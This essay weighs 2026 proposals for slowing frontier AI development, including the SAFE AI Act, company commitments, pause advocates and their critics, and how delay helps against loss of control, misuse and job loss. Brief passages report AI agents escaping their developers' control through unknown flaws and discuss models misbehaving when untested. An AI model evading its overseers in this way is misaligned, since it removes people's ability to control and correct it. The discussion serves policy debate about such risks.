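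Some members of Congress want the government to be able to require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would grant that power, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until mid-2028, well after the period in which Amodei fears a far more damaging swarm.

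| Proposal (2026) | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, July | Tools for a possible slowdown | Nobody |
| White House accord, September | Controls, audits and outside evaluators | Nobody in law |
| Anthropic's steps, November | A 14-day wait and a training delay, among others | Anthropic, for as long as it chooses |
| OpenAI's limits, November | Shared limits on capability | Nobody |
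| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators and limits on the rate of progress | Nobody unless it becomes law |

California's SB 53 might give some of these promises legal force. If Anthropic wrote the 14-day wait into its published safety framework, the state could in principle enforce it, at least until the company amended the framework.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation and that a veto-proof bipartisan majority is unlikely. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass rules stricter than any federal law, so the first binding limit on the pace of AI development could come from a state.

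### A pause first, and for longer

The AI Futures Project supports much of what Amodei proposes, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. But Lifland does not believe researchers are only a year or two away from knowing, with high confidence, how to align AI that far exceeds human abilities. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown.

If the US slowed down by two years and China didn't, China would take the lead. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei would try to hold China back by blocking its access to advanced chips and foreign data centers, protecting trade secrets, and stopping its developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Lifland doubts that this will be enough, so he wants an international agreement.

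He therefore recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then negotiating a joint slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the US would resume development as slowly as it could without losing. This plan could give up part of the American lead without securing a deal, while Amodei's could use up the whole lead before alignment is ready. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* accepts that starting with domestic rules may be good.

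Lifland would also rather cap the computing power that companies use for research than adopt Amodei's capability thresholds. An inspector can count chips, but deciding whether a company's safeguards match its model's abilities requires judgment. Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are unavoidable given how little anyone knows about assessing these risks. But a cap would treat careful and reckless companies the same way.

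Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, thinks even the staff letter is too mild. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he questions whether security measures and oversight would be any use against a superintelligent machine that is improving itself. If he is right, extra time is useful mainly for persuading governments not to build such a machine, and spending it on repairs would be a mistake.

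### Reasons not to slow down

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the best-known reply to the 2023 letter, sees the companies' proposals as regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself. She wants authorities to apply existing liability law instead. The leading companies would gain from some kinds of slowdown. Risk assessments, licensed tests and resident evaluators cost money that a new competitor may not have, and a limit on capability would make the current leaders harder to overtake.

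Anthropic has given critics some evidence for this suspicion. In October, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act. He argues that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Many AI safety advocates also criticized the bill, so the suspicion isn't confined to people who dismiss catastrophic risk. Amodei's November principles are much stricter and would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He also says that a company's compliance should not protect it from lawsuits, which leaves room for the remedy Gebru prefers.

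Liability needs no new agency and no prediction about which model is dangerous, and it applies to every company. It could also deter quite large accidents. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so a lawsuit over hundreds of billions of dollars in damage would matter a great deal to its owners. But a court can award damages only after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people.

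Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor favor resilience because they expect rivals to match any dangerous capability within months. A hospital that has patched its software is safer no matter who attacks it, and it stays safer after a slowdown ends. Patching also protects against agents that escape their developers' control, since they need weaknesses to exploit just as criminals do. But the hospital can't patch a flaw that nobody has reported, and OpenAI's agents escaped through previously unknown flaws.

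Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, rejects coordination altogether, even though his chief scientist signed the staff letter. There is a good case for refusing. Competitors that agree to hold back a product usually break antitrust law, because customers get less choice and pay more. OpenAI itself says in its November statement that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A shared limit could also spread one mistake across the industry if all the companies relied on the same faulty safety test. Zuckerberg's refusal still weakens any voluntary agreement, because the others would have to slow down while Meta caught up. Amodei makes a similar point in arguing for binding rules. He warns that one company's defection is enough to put the public at risk.

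A slowdown would also lead to deaths if it delayed medical advances. Amodei knows this from experience, since his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later.

### When extra time reduces a backlog

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asks what a pause is for, and Amodei answers that companies would use the time to repair their models and safeguards. Whether they would catch up depends on how quickly they find and fix faults.

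The following example is invented. A laboratory starts with 120 known faults that it has not fixed. After m months, the number is:

120 + m × (faults found per month − faults fixed per month)

| Situation | Found per month | Fixed per month | Known faults after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 30 | 20 | 180 |
| Slower development, same repair staff | 18 | 20 | 108 |
| Slower development, more repair staff | 18 | 35 | 18 |
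| Training paused, repair staff cut | 10 | 5 | 150 |

At full speed, the backlog of faults keeps growing. Slower development lets the laboratory catch up because new models bring fewer new faults, but clearing the backlog would take five years with the same staff, or about seven months with more repair staff. The pause produces the fewest new faults, but the backlog still grows because the laboratory has cut its repair work, as a company might if it couldn't sell a better model and had to save money.

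AI tools that speed up research will not necessarily help. If, with development at full speed, they doubled the rates at which the laboratory finds and fixes faults, it would find 60 a month and fix 40, and its backlog would grow twice as fast. To help, the tools have to speed up repair more than development. Anthropic's 14-day wait should help a little, because during that time the newest model can work on safety and security but not on capabilities.

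Suppose there are also 40 faults that no existing test reveals. They remain in all four situations, and a laboratory that cleared its list would wrongly think it had finished. Extra time reduces their number only if researchers use it to invent better tests. Those tests would make the list of known faults longer at first, although the models would be no worse.

Anthropic's staff transfers suggest it is aiming for the third situation in the table. The company says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, with its models doing much of the searching. That number doesn't show whether the backlog is shrinking, because nobody outside the company knows how many issues remain or how fast new ones appear. An embedded evaluator could measure both. A regulator could then extend a slowdown as long as the company was fixing issues faster than new ones appeared, and question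 the slowdown's value if it wasn't.

### Loss of control

Loss of control is the reason for slowing down that depends most on faults researchers haven't found. Engineering fixes have made misbehavior rarer in the situations that Anthropic and OpenAI know how to simulate. But a Google DeepMind researcher who signed the staff letter as Xerxes said, "We cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters."

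Openness helps companies learn from one another's accidents, as it did in the summer, but it can't reveal a fault that hasn't yet caused visible trouble.

Unlike the other two remedies, a delay gives researchers longer to find such a fault before a model becomes capable enough to do irreversible harm with it. But the delay has to be long enough for someone to find the fault, and Amodei and Lifland disagree by years about how long that is. A pause could also be badly designed. If it stopped companies from training models but let them keep buying chips, they could build a much larger model as soon as the pause ended, and researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

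### Misuse

Criminals who use AI need access to a model and a target they can harm, so there are more ways to stop them. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests and can block suspicious accounts. The owners of likely targets can improve their defenses.

In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. The finding strongly supports fixes and resilience over a slowdown. The attackers used cheap open models or illicitly resold access, and stopping the next frontier training run would not have removed either.

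The finding has limits, though. Good practice prevents attacks only where people follow it, and many hospitals and small firms do not. The agency could also judge only the attacks it had seen, which may leave out the most skillful ones. And if attacks become cheap enough to launch in much larger numbers, a small failure rate can still do a lot of damage. In a hypothetical case, defenses that stop 98% of attacks would let through 20 out of 1,000, but 200 out of 10,000.

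Delay would help more against attacks that are really new. Open models match the abilities of frontier models after some months, so slowing the frontier would probably delay criminals' access to new abilities. Defenders could use that time to find and patch flaws. A developer can get some of this benefit without slowing training, by delaying a model's release and letting defenders use it first. Anthropic's pause on general releases is one example. Delaying release does not help if somebody steals the model, which is one reason Anthropic gives for improving its security before the next training run.

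Because openness can also help attackers, Amodei would have companies share sensitive details with regulators or evaluators instead of publishing them.

Biological weapons are the hardest case because nobody can recall a virus once it is released, whereas a company can restore its files after a cyberattack. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would help whether or not AI development slowed, but it would take time to set up everywhere. A delay could therefore be valuable if governments used it to put screening in place.

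### Economic disruption

Engineering fixes do little for people whose jobs AI takes over. A program that does an accountant's work well has no fault to repair, and making it more accurate would help her employer replace her sooner. If companies disclosed how customers use their models, governments could see which occupations were changing and plan support for the workers in them.

A slowdown would give workers and governments more time to adjust, but perhaps not much more. On Lifland's estimates, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. That is too short for an accountant to retrain as a nurse, but it might be long enough for a legislature to extend unemployment benefits. A delay of several years would help the accountant much more, but it would also postpone cheaper services and new medicines for everyone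 else, including people who don't have jobs.

### A say for the public

Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slower development would leave more time for public debate. OpenAI likewise says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a procedure for making that decision.

Fixing a model's errors doesn't give the public any influence over whether a company builds the next one. Disclosure is more useful, because voters and legislators can't debate a training run they don't know about. They could learn about new models months before release from the required risk assessments, if companies had to publish at least a summary.

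Delay gives people time to use that information, which matters because lawmakers are slow. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month lead time is several times longer than any waiting period Amodei has proposed to start with. But people also need the power to change the outcome. Amsterdam's council of welfare recipients had enough time to object to the city's fraud model, and advised abandoning it the year before the live pilot, but the city went ahead.
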